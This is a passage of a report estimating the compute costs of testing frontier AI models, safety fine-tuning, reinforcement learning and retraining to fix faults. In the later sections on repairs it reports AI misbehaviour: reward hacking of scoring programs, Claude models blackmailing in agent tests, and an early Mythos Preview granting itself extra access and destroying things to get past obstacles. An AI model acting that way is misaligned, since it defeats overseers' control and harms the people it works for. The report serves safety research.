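The constant c is the number of tokens for a task of unit length. If a is 1, a task that takes a human ten times as long takes an agent ten times as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it takes five times as many. Token use varies a lot around this trend, but the trend fits the results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

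If horizons double every 4.7 months, the tasks at the edge of a model's ability become nearly six times as long each year. Under the power law, tests at that edge would then need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens per attempt each year.

That estimate may be too low. AISI labels the exponent as forthcoming work, and it does not fit well with the round numbers AISI gives as an illustration: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, but going from thousands of tokens to millions is at least a hundredfold increase, which requires an exponent above 1. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, also found that tokens grew faster than human time. Problems that take humans ten times as long needed about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, an exponent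 of about 1.2. At that rate, budgets would have to grow about eightfold a year.

AISI's exponent may be lower because its data include only solved tasks. Omitting long tasks that needed more tokens than the budget allowed would make the slope look flatter than it is.

Newer models use tokens more efficiently in some areas. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six benchmarks, later models solved the tasks within their reach with fewer output tokens. Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons agents may use more compute. They may take on larger tasks, or they may use more compute relative to what a human would cost for the same work. The power law is about larger tasks. Repeating an old test on a new model may well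 take less compute, but once the model solves nearly everything on it, evaluators need longer tasks, which use up the compute saved.

It is less clear whether newer models also gain more from each extra token. AISI finds that they do, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds no consistent trend. Both find that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, which is enough to make testing more expensive.

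### Why short attempts are a poor substitute

Splitting a budget of 50 million tokens into ten attempts of 5 million, instead of making one long attempt, often fails on hard tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed on a given task varies fairly little from run to run. If successful runs on a task nearly all need around 20 million tokens, ten runs that stop at 5 million will probably all fail.

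This also explains why the overall score rises smoothly. Each task has a rough budget threshold, and if the thresholds are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets the model solve about the same number of additional tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, because a fresh start on a self-contained question uses few tokens. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did only slightly better than one, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Newer models benefited less from the split. Three of them, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

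However, costs rise less than proportionally when the cap is raised, because many attempts end early. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the model got no feedback, fewer than 8% of attempts used the whole budget on four of the five benchmarks, and about a third did on TerminalBench.

Research on very long runs cannot rely on that saving. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agents a target of 100 million tokens per session and restarted any agent that stopped early. The compute budget limited the study to 14 problems. With five sessions per agent on each problem, that comes to 28 billion tokens, including cached ones.

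### Cheaper abilities, more expensive tests

Evaluation costs rise as models improve even though the price of a given level of performance has been falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) used benchmark results and archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of running a benchmark changed over time for models with the same score. That cost fell about five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms accounted for roughly a threefold fall, and cheaper hardware and competition for the rest.

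Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues use an example to show how both can be true. Suppose inference becomes ten times cheaper, but beating the record score takes 100 times as much inference. Matching the old record now costs a tenth of what it did, while setting the new one costs ten times what the old one originally did. Evaluators who test the strongest models always pay this higher cost.

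Both rates are uncertain. For a set of PhD-level science questions, the 90% interval for the yearly price fall is 2.4- to 11.5-fold. For the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it is 0.7- to 32-fold, so prices there may not have fallen. The estimates for the best models are even weaker because they are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or increased across all models, not just the best. Average costs on SWE-bench Verified were roughly constant, but some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Because the benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, the increases came from larger models and longer reasoning. Longer tasks, which the power law describes, add to the cost separately. The analysis leaves out most of the long agentic tests where that matters.

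### Testing at release or a year later

Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs $100,000 at release. At the rates above, reaching the same score a year later would cost $10,000 to $20,000. The saving comes from switching to a newer, cheaper model that is equally capable. Gundlach and colleagues note that companies rarely change the price of an existing proprietary model, so an evaluator who waits a year to test the original model may save almost nothing.

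The later test would also come too late for the decision to release the model. Meanwhile, other people gain access to the same abilities, sometimes through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI found that a recent open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. With prices falling five- to tenfold a year, an evaluator who waited that long would save perhaps 40 to 75%, but would learn about a dangerous ability when it was already available to download.

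Falling prices are a reason to test with larger budgets at release. Few criminals may bother with a cyberattack that takes $10,000 worth of tokens today, but a year later the same attack would cost $1,000 to $2,000. An evaluator who uses ten times as much compute as an attacker can afford today can see what the attacker will be able to afford in 12 to 17 months. One sensible way to choose the budget is to decide how far ahead the result needs to hold.

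In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (May 31, 2025), Cottier argued for early testing and estimated that thorough and timely evaluation would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". Cottier gave no breakdown of this estimate and assumed that prices fall 9- to 900-fold a year, much faster than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower rates partly to counting the extra tokens that newer models use per question, and partly to starting in 2024, after what may have been an unusually steep early fall.

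A rough calculation suggests that Cottier's estimate fits a broad programme better than a single test. One of the evaluations that Jorgensen and colleagues studied has 107 tasks with five runs each. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, it would cost around $5,400 per model. Running ten evaluations of that size on 20 models or checkpoints a year would cost about $1.1 million. More expensive models or longer simulations could raise the total well above that. Cottier's estimate also predates the first models to make good use of very large budgets.

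### Curves, minimum budgets and forecasts

The simplest remedy is to report a curve of the score at every budget up to the maximum. AISI already does this, and Brown proposes it for evaluations generally in a 2026 ICML talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. Brown also proposes updating preparedness frameworks, which link a model's tested abilities to safeguards, to account for realistic use with a lot of compute.

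Measuring an agent's performance across a range of token budgets takes no more compute than measuring it at the largest budget. If an agent solves a task after 12 million tokens, evaluators can infer that it would have failed with 10 million and succeeded with 15 million, without running either test. In a July note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) points out that this inference may be wrong, because an agent that knows it has a small budget may work differently from one that expects a large budget. The early part of a long run may therefore not match a short run. METR says it is unclear how large the difference is in practice.

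METR also describes the expenditure horizon, a measure that uses the whole curve. It is the highest spending at which an agent still does at least as well as a human with the same money. The number becomes unstable if the agent's and the human's curves have similar slopes, and it does not exist if the agent is better at every level of spending.

Evaluators who plot a curve must still decide where to stop. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success at several budgets, by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. This figure should fall as attempts get long enough to work, then rise again once most of the extra tokens go to hopeless runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good choice for estimating what an attack would cost. It is less suitable for finding out whether a model can carry out an attack at all, because rare successes may occur only at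 larger budgets.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for that purpose, by checking whether a model is still reaching new tasks as the budget grows. This remains work in progress. McFadyen and colleagues use a related rule of thumb, under which a curve counts as flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is below one point per tenfold increase:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log10(2)

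The rule is very sensitive to chance. A slope of one point corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, so with 100 tasks and five attempts each, two late successes in 500 attempts are enough to change a curve's classification from flat to rising. By this rule, all ten models were still improving on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at 50 million tokens.

Even a truly flat curve can have different causes. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it apparently got stuck, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. A minimum budget also goes out of date. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, but later models generally kept improving at larger budgets.

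Forecasting the results of long runs from short ones would save the most compute. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, and could tell successive generations of AI models apart. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation, with 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, could use nearly 27 billion. Short runs may therefore be enough to track whether models are improving.

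Predicting which dangerous tasks a new model can complete is much harder. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models become able to do tasks that are hard to predict from older models and limited data. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A forecast could miss the new ability that a safety team is looking for, and Jorgensen and colleagues expect that evaluators will have to keep paying for longer runs.

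## What safety fine-tuning costs compared with pre-training

When an evaluation finds a fault, developers usually try fine-tuning first because it doesn't require repeating pre-training. For a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, supervised fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes less than 0.01% of the pre-training compute, which is less than the evaluation round in the earlier example used. However, safety fine-tuning can conflict with the long reinforcement learning runs that developers now use to make models more capable. Those runs can undo earlier safety training, and safety training done afterwards can undo some of the new capability.

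### Where each method spends compute

Supervised fine-tuning for safety includes examples of refusing harmful requests. Each token takes 6N FLOP, as in pre-training, so fine-tuning on T tokens, counting repeats, takes T/D as much compute as pre-training on D tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its reasoning model R1 on about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Those examples total 4.3 billion tokens, so two to three passes over them take 0.06 to 0.09% of the compute for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens.

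Reinforcement learning also has to generate the text it trains on. In DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question (16 in one of the paper's runs). The software scores them and calculates for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Reinforcement learning makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Generating a token and training on it takes 8N FLOP for a model with N parameters, so reinforcement learning on T tokens uses 4T/(3D) as much compute as pre-training on D tokens. For 100 billion tokens of reinforcement learning and 15 trillion of pre-training, that is about 0.9%.

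Some of this compute is wasted, because when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This should happen more often as safety training succeeds and the model refuses more of the dangerous requests in all 16 answers.

The 4T/(3D) figure is a minimum because it leaves out scoring. A program can check a maths answer with very little compute, but judging whether an answer is harmful usually takes a person or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers and developers train a reward model to predict the rankings. The reward model then processes every answer. A frozen copy of the original model usually does so too, so that the algorithm can penalise the new model for drifting too far from it. PPO, an older algorithm, adds a value model that estimates the final reward from an unfinished answer.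 This model is usually about as large as the main model and also has to be trained. If all these models are full-sized, each token takes 20N FLOP: 2N to generate it, 6N for the reward model, frozen copy and value model to process it, and 12N to train the main and value models on it.

With AI feedback, a language model does the scoring. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later DeepSeek model, describes a judge that receives a separate list of criteria for each prompt. If the judge were as large as the main model and wrote as many tokens as it read, it would add 4N per token, bringing the total to 12N.

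Training on written principles combines several of these steps. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers, then run reinforcement learning in which a model picks which of two answers better fits the principles. If the draft, criticism and rewrite are equally long, generating all three takes 6N FLOP per token of the final answer. Training on that answer takes another 6N, so the first stage takes twice as much compute as ordinary supervised tuning.

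LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction. A table of parameters W with d rows and d columns becomes W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 10,000 and r = 16, the correction has 320,000 parameters, compared with 100 million in W. The compute falls much less than the number of trained parameters, because each token still passes through the whole model (2N) and the error signal still travels back through it (another 2N). LoRA saves only the 2N otherwise used to calculate changes to the frozen parameters, or a third of the total. Its main advantage is that it needs much less memory, since training software stores several extra numbers for each parameter it changes. A team can therefore tune a large model on fewer chips.

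| Method | FLOP per token | Fraction of pre-training | Cost of 1 billion tokens if D is 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning with LoRA | 4N | 2T/(3D) | 0.004% |
| Supervised tuning | 6N | T/D | 0.007% |
| Reinforcement learning, scored by a program | 8N | 4T/(3D) | 0.009% |
| Supervised tuning on self-revised answers | 12N | 2T/D | 0.013% |
| Reinforcement learning, scored by a full-sized AI judge | 12N | 2T/D | 0.013% |
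| Human feedback with PPO, all models full-sized | 20N | 10T/(3D) | 0.022% |

The most compute-intensive method uses only five times as much compute per token as the least intensive. The number of tokens can vary by a factor of a hundred or more, so it affects total compute much more than the choice of method does.

### Why the ratio is higher in dollars

The ratio in dollars is the ratio in FLOP multiplied by the utilisation of pre-training and divided by the utilisation of the tuning run. Supervised tuning uses chips about as efficiently as pre-training does, so its ratio hardly changes. Reinforcement learning uses them less efficiently, so its ratio rises. Within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, pre-training might run at 25% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, which would raise the 0.9% above to 2.2%. If reinforcement learning ran at 3%, the ratio would be 7.4%.

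Slow text generation is only one reason. Answers also differ in length, so chips can sit idle while the longest ones finish. DeepSeek's system moves models on and off the chips between generating, scoring and training. Scoring can also be slow, for example when a program has to run the model's code to test it, so DeepSeek overlaps scoring with other steps.

Better software can recover much of the loss. The Allen Institute for AI made its reinforcement learning four times faster, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025). One developer's ratio of fine-tuning to pre-training cost in dollars is therefore a poor guide to another's, even if both train on the same number of tokens.

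### What developers have disclosed

InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early, well-documented case. OpenAI reported its compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP). DeepSeek gives GPU-hours for its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and for R1 in the R1 paper. For Olmo 3, a fully open model, Ettinger and colleagues give the number of chips and days for most stages, from which GPU-hours can be calculated.

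| Model | Pre-training | Post-training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 3,640 petaflop/s-days (GPT-3) | 65 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 2.66 million GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million GPU-hours (same base model) | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | about 1.04 million GPU-hours | 113,000 GPU-hours for the last 21 days of reinforcement learning | 11% |
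| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | not stated | not stated | more than 10% |

The V3 figure is low partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from R1-series models, and the 5,000 hours presumably don't include training those models. The R1 total includes 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned its reasoning through reinforcement learning alone. Creating data for supervised tuning took another 5,000 hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total was $294,000, excluding DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model.

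Estimates of the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning conflict. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3.75% of pre-training compute, which matches the chip hours DeepSeek disclosed. Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth. The lower figure is more credible. Measuring in FLOP instead of hours can't explain the difference, because the chips would have had to do about five times as many operations per hour as in pre-training, and reinforcement learning normally slows them down. Epoch AI may have made its estimate before DeepSeek published the hours.

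The Olmo record also shows how much compute goes to finding good settings. For supervised tuning, the team tried four learning rates (which control how strongly each batch changes the model) in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Together, these runs took about 37,000 GPU-hours. Post-training took nine of the project's first 56 days, including at least a day of reinforcement learning lost to technical problems.

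The ratio of fine-tuning to pre-training compute can be much higher when a developer starts from someone else's model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 17,200 GPU-hours of supervised tuning, 763 of reinforcement learning and 35,000 of continued pre-training. Supervised tuning used about half as many GPU-hours as continued pre-training, but this comparison excludes the original developer's pre-training. The list also leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries.

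### How fast reinforcement learning has grown

Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to its successor, o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. It expected reasoning training to soon account for most of the compute used to train leading models.

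DeepSeek's growth was apparently much slower. Eleven months passed between R1 and V3.2, long enough for at least a 150-fold increase at Epoch AI's rate, which would have raised DeepSeek's ratio from 5.5% to at least 800%. The reported ratio for V3.2 is "exceeding 10%", which could mean well over 10% but is unlikely to mean 800%. Very fast growth is easier from a small base. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, it can't keep growing tenfold every few months unless the whole training budget does too.

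Developers still have a reason to keep spending more. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the success rate R depends on the compute C, and found that this curve fits well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most runs stop long before the curve flattens. Over the range they cover, each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points. A developer who stops early therefore forgoes capability that more compute would add.

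### How much of the growth is safety training

Almost none of the growth seems to come from safety training. DeepSeek trained specialist models in six domains with large-scale reinforcement learning, then used their answers to train DeepSeek-V3.2. The domains were mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search.

The R1 paper allows a rough estimate of how much of R1's fine-tuning compute went to safety. Its reinforcement learning data contain about 146,000 questions, of which 12,000, or about 8%, test harmlessness. If these questions used 8% of the 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 itself, they would have taken about 3,400 GPU-hours, or 0.13% of pre-training, and cost less than $7,000.

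Even that figure is probably too high, because answers to general questions are short. In R1's supervised data, general questions make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens. If answers in reinforcement learning had similar lengths, the harmlessness questions would account for about 3% of the tokens, and safety would take about 0.05% as much compute as pre-training. This estimate excludes training the reward model for harmlessness and any safety examples in the supervised data, which the paper doesn't list separately.

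Other disclosures are less helpful. Ettinger and colleagues break down Olmo's costs by stage, but a model can learn mathematics, instruction following and refusals in a single stage. To measure the compute used for safety directly, outsiders would need the number of tokens used for each purpose at each stage, including those in discarded answers.

DeepSeek's experience suggests one reason capability training grew so much faster. A program can check maths answers reliably, so DeepSeek could run reinforcement learning on maths for thousands of steps. It ran only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable check, because a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model that scores its answers. In one DeepSeek experiment, a model's helpfulness reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. Harmlessness training also relies on a learned reward model. If it has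 the same problem, more compute would not make the model safer without a better way to score its answers.

Projects devoted entirely to safety also tend to be small. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests safety training in a stage between pre-training and post-training. One supervised tuning run on a 4-billion-parameter model took about an hour and a half on four workstation GPUs. The main experiments together took about 15 days on the same machine, or 1,440 GPU-hours, mostly for mid-training and reinforcement learning.

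### When capability training undoes safety training

Later training for another purpose may undo a model's safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with three reasoning models that other developers had built from it. They asked each 1,000 harmful questions. The original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of them, and the reasoning models to 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4%. None of the three had gone through a separate round of safety training after learning to reason.

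One remedy is to repeat the safety training afterwards. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples, repeated five times. They used either plain refusals with a short, fixed line of reasoning or SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning before each answer. On eight H200 chips, training took about 10 minutes with the plain refusals and about 15 with SafeChain, or at most two GPU-hours.

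Safety tuning takes so little compute that a developer could repeat it after every capability run. Three rounds of a billion tokens each would take 0.02% of the compute needed to pre-train the same model on 15 trillion tokens. Each round would also need a new safety evaluation, which could easily take more compute than the tuning.

### What safety tuning costs in capability

Repeating the safety training had a much larger cost in lost reasoning ability. Researchers call this the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's reasoning performance after safety tuning, or zero if performance doesn't fall. Huang and colleagues measured the following scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and the following rates of harmful answers:

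| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after plain refusals | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after plain refusals | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The original Qwen model scored 40.4% on GPQA, so ten minutes of training on refusals had erased all the three models' GPQA gains from reasoning training. SafeChain did less damage but left the models less safe than the plain refusals did. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA and didn't become any safer.

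s1.1-32B lost an average of 30.9 points across GPQA and two maths benchmarks after fine-tuning on plain refusals, and 7.1 after fine-tuning on SafeChain. The smaller figure is not very reliable, because nearly half of it comes from AIME, a maths competition with only 30 questions, where the model got three fewer right. The SafeChain paper had reported that training on the dataset could improve reasoning on some benchmarks.

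The plain refusals are probably close to a worst case, because all the examples were harmful questions with the same short reasoning, and the model may have learned to stop thinking carefully about any question. A developer would normally mix in ordinary questions. DeepSeek did this in R1's last training stage, which combined reasoning problems with questions on helpfulness and harmlessness. R1's GPQA score rose from 71.2% to 71.5% and its AIME score from 78.1% to 79.8%, so the reasoning problems made up for any loss from the safety questions. But R1 was not very safe. DeepSeek rates its built-in safety as moderate, and Huang and colleagues cite a test in which automated attacks succeeded every time.

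*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss of performance as inevitable. It describes earlier work in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models reduced the loss most but did not remove it. The R1 results suggest that lower benchmark scores are not inevitable, at least with a modest amount of safety training.

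Recovering even a small capability loss from safety tuning (a "safety tax") can take far more compute than the tuning itself. Suppose reinforcement learning used 10% as much compute as pre-training, and each doubling of reinforcement learning compute adds five points to the model's score. Recovering five lost points would take another 10% of pre-training compute, or 1,500 times the compute needed to tune on a billion tokens. The extra capability training might also weaken the safety training.

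Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the loss of capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes methods that take safety examples from an existing reasoning model or freeze the parameters most important for reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the text is familiar to the model. In their test, a DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain examples, which a related DeepSeek model had written, lost only one point on GPQA but remained nearly as unsafe as before. *SAVeR²* starts with supervised tuning on safety reasoning, selects training examples of moderate difficulty and then uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This takes more compute than supervised tuning alone, but the extra compute would be worthwhile if it prevented even a small loss of capability.

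### Training for safety and capability together

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences in a single reinforcement learning stage, rather than one after another. The company says this prevents the forgetting that often occurs in multi-stage training.

The drawback is that the safety examples become part of a much longer run, so the developer would have to repeat the whole stage to see exactly how a different set would have changed the final model. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of V3.2's post-training compute went to this stage, but it ran for thousands of steps, so repeating it would be expensive even if the safety examples were a tiny part of the data. The last part of Olmo's reinforcement learning took three weeks and 113,000 GPU-hours, or about $226,000 at $2 an hour, while tuning a model of the same size on SafeChain took two GPU-hours. A safety round can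 therefore cost more than 50,000 times as much, even with no more safety data.

Instead of repeating the full run every time, developers can test a change on a smaller model, restart from a late checkpoint, or stop the run early and extrapolate. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict its results at 100,000, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found predictions in mathematics reliable up to twice the compute. Predictions for coding and planning were less accurate. Even where extrapolating this far works, it only halves the compute, and a curve for maths scores may be of little use in predicting whether a model will still refuse harmful requests at the end of the run.

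DeepSeek's specialist models suggest that a developer could also train a safety specialist separately and improve it as often as necessary without retraining the other specialists. The final model would still have to learn from all the specialists and go through the combined stage, but most of the trial and error could happen before that.

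## When a fault sends developers back to an earlier training stage

Fine-tuning doesn't remove every fault. A model may keep a tendency it picked up in pre-training, or it may have learned an unwanted behavior during reinforcement learning. The developer then has to choose how far back to go. Each training stage starts from the checkpoint the previous stage produced, so going back to an early checkpoint discards all later training. The developer has to repeat that training and then the safety evaluations, which often takes far more compute than the repair itself.

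### The possible repairs, in order of cost

The repairs that take the least compute leave the model unchanged. Developers can add an instruction to the system prompt, the text a model reads before every conversation, or use a second model as a filter to screen requests and answers. An instruction takes minutes to write and requires only a new evaluation. Developers have to build a filter, which then adds compute to every request. By the 2N rule, a filter that reads every token and has a twentieth of the main model's active parameters adds about 5% to the compute for serving customers. Neither measure removes the fault from the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

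Developers can correct some faults, such as refusing harmless questions, by fine-tuning the model further on examples. This uses very little compute and takes a few hours or days, after which they have to evaluate the model again. But the new behaviour may not last. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models resist further training and drift back towards what they learned in pre-training.

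Repeating reinforcement learning makes sense when the rewards caused the fault. If a model can trick the program that scores its answers, training reinforces the trick, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Developers fix the scoring, rerun the stage from the checkpoint before it, and redo any later safety tuning. This took about a tenth of pre-training compute for Olmo, but it may take far more at the largest companies. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. By the 4T/(3D) rule, that would be 89% of the compute for pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens.

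Developers can also go back to the last part of pre-training, often called mid-training, when they switch to higher-quality text. This can change the model's broad tendencies, but they must then repeat all of post-training. Repeating all of pre-training with the relevant text removed is the most dependable way to keep a model from learning something, but developers must then repeat every later stage too.

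The table shows how much of the final training run each repair repeats. The times assume that pre-training takes 100 days and reinforcement learning takes three weeks, as the last part of Olmo's did. They leave out evaluation and the work of finding the cause.

| Repair | Share of final run, if reinforcement learning takes a tenth as much compute as pre-training | Share of final run, if it takes as much as pre-training | Training time |
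|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0% | 0% | none |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 0.006% | 0.003% | hours to days |
| Reinforcement learning | 9% | 50% | 3 weeks or more |
| Last tenth of pre-training, then reinforcement learning | 18% | 55% | 1 month or more |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 4 months or more |

If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, a developer who has to repeat reinforcement learning anyway can also redo the last tenth of pre-training with little extra compute. Redoing all of pre-training would still nearly double the compute needed.

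### Finding the cause first

Developers can sometimes fix a fault that began in pre-training without repeating pre-training. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic traces blackmail by Claude models working as agents to behaviour that the models learned in pre-training and that post-training had not suppressed enough. The remedy, which took several months to develop, involved new training data that looked very different from the blackmail test. Anthropic says it applies a remedy to a subtle fault like this only once it is confident that it understands the cause.

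Anthropic treats simpler faults differently, adding examples to correct badly calibrated refusals and fixing the reward or the task to address reward hacking. It has deliberately left some behaviour alone, including whistleblowing, because it hasn't done the analysis needed for a proper fix.

A fix aimed too closely at a test can raise the score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic therefore builds a small evaluation that recreates the fault, tests fixes on it, and takes the training data from a separate source. It keeps its main audits and monitoring out of this process.

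Mythos Preview also needed changes to its reinforcement learning. When Anthropic's staff began using an early version, it sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or destroyed things to get round an obstacle. Anthropic added several training environments that provoke and penalise such behaviour. Some start with the misbehaviour already in the transcript, so that the model learns to admit what went wrong and not make it worse. Anthropic didn't know how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally, so the evaluations before then had not been enough to show that the training needed changing.

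### Early work on safety in pre-training

Developers who go back to pre-training need to know what to change. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) was an early attempt to find out, using models that are tiny by current standards. It compared several ways of training on scored text to reduce toxic language and leaks of personal information. One filtered out text with bad scores. Another, conditional training, kept all the text but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains. The model learned to tell the two apart, and the developer could then ask it for the good kind.

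The 2023 experiments also tested whether fine-tuning could achieve the same thing, introducing the scores only in a later run of 1.6 billion tokens. Models that had seen the scores from the start did better, though conditional training caused some loss of capability. The result is mainly of historical interest because the models were much simpler than today's and had none of the long reinforcement learning that now follows pre-training.

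*Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful text into safer forms, such as a conversation in which a parent discusses the original ideas with a middle-school-age child and explains why some are sensitive. Its models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Tice and colleagues cite *Safety Pretraining* as evidence that models can end up safer if they see some toxic material in pre-training than if developers filter it out. Rewriting takes more compute than filtering because a model has to generate every replacement document.

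### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering training data to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

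The classifier used 0.83% as many FLOP as training the model, but the whole filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is about 14% of the 20,000 H100-hours that Tice and colleagues report for a training run of the same size, so the FLOP figure understates how much GPU time filtering took. The share would be much smaller for a large model, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model trained on it. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the classifier's share of FLOP would fall from 0.83% to about 0.06%. A developer can also reuse the filtered text for later models.

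The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no measurable loss in other areas. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted relearning it for 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred.

Fine-tuning could match filtering as long as nobody tampered with the model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. But it quickly stopped working after further training, even on harmless Wikipedia articles,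 while the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge.

The case for repeating pre-training is therefore strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them and they can't be recalled after release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers gains less from filtering, since it can control who fine-tunes the model and combine circuit breaking with monitoring.

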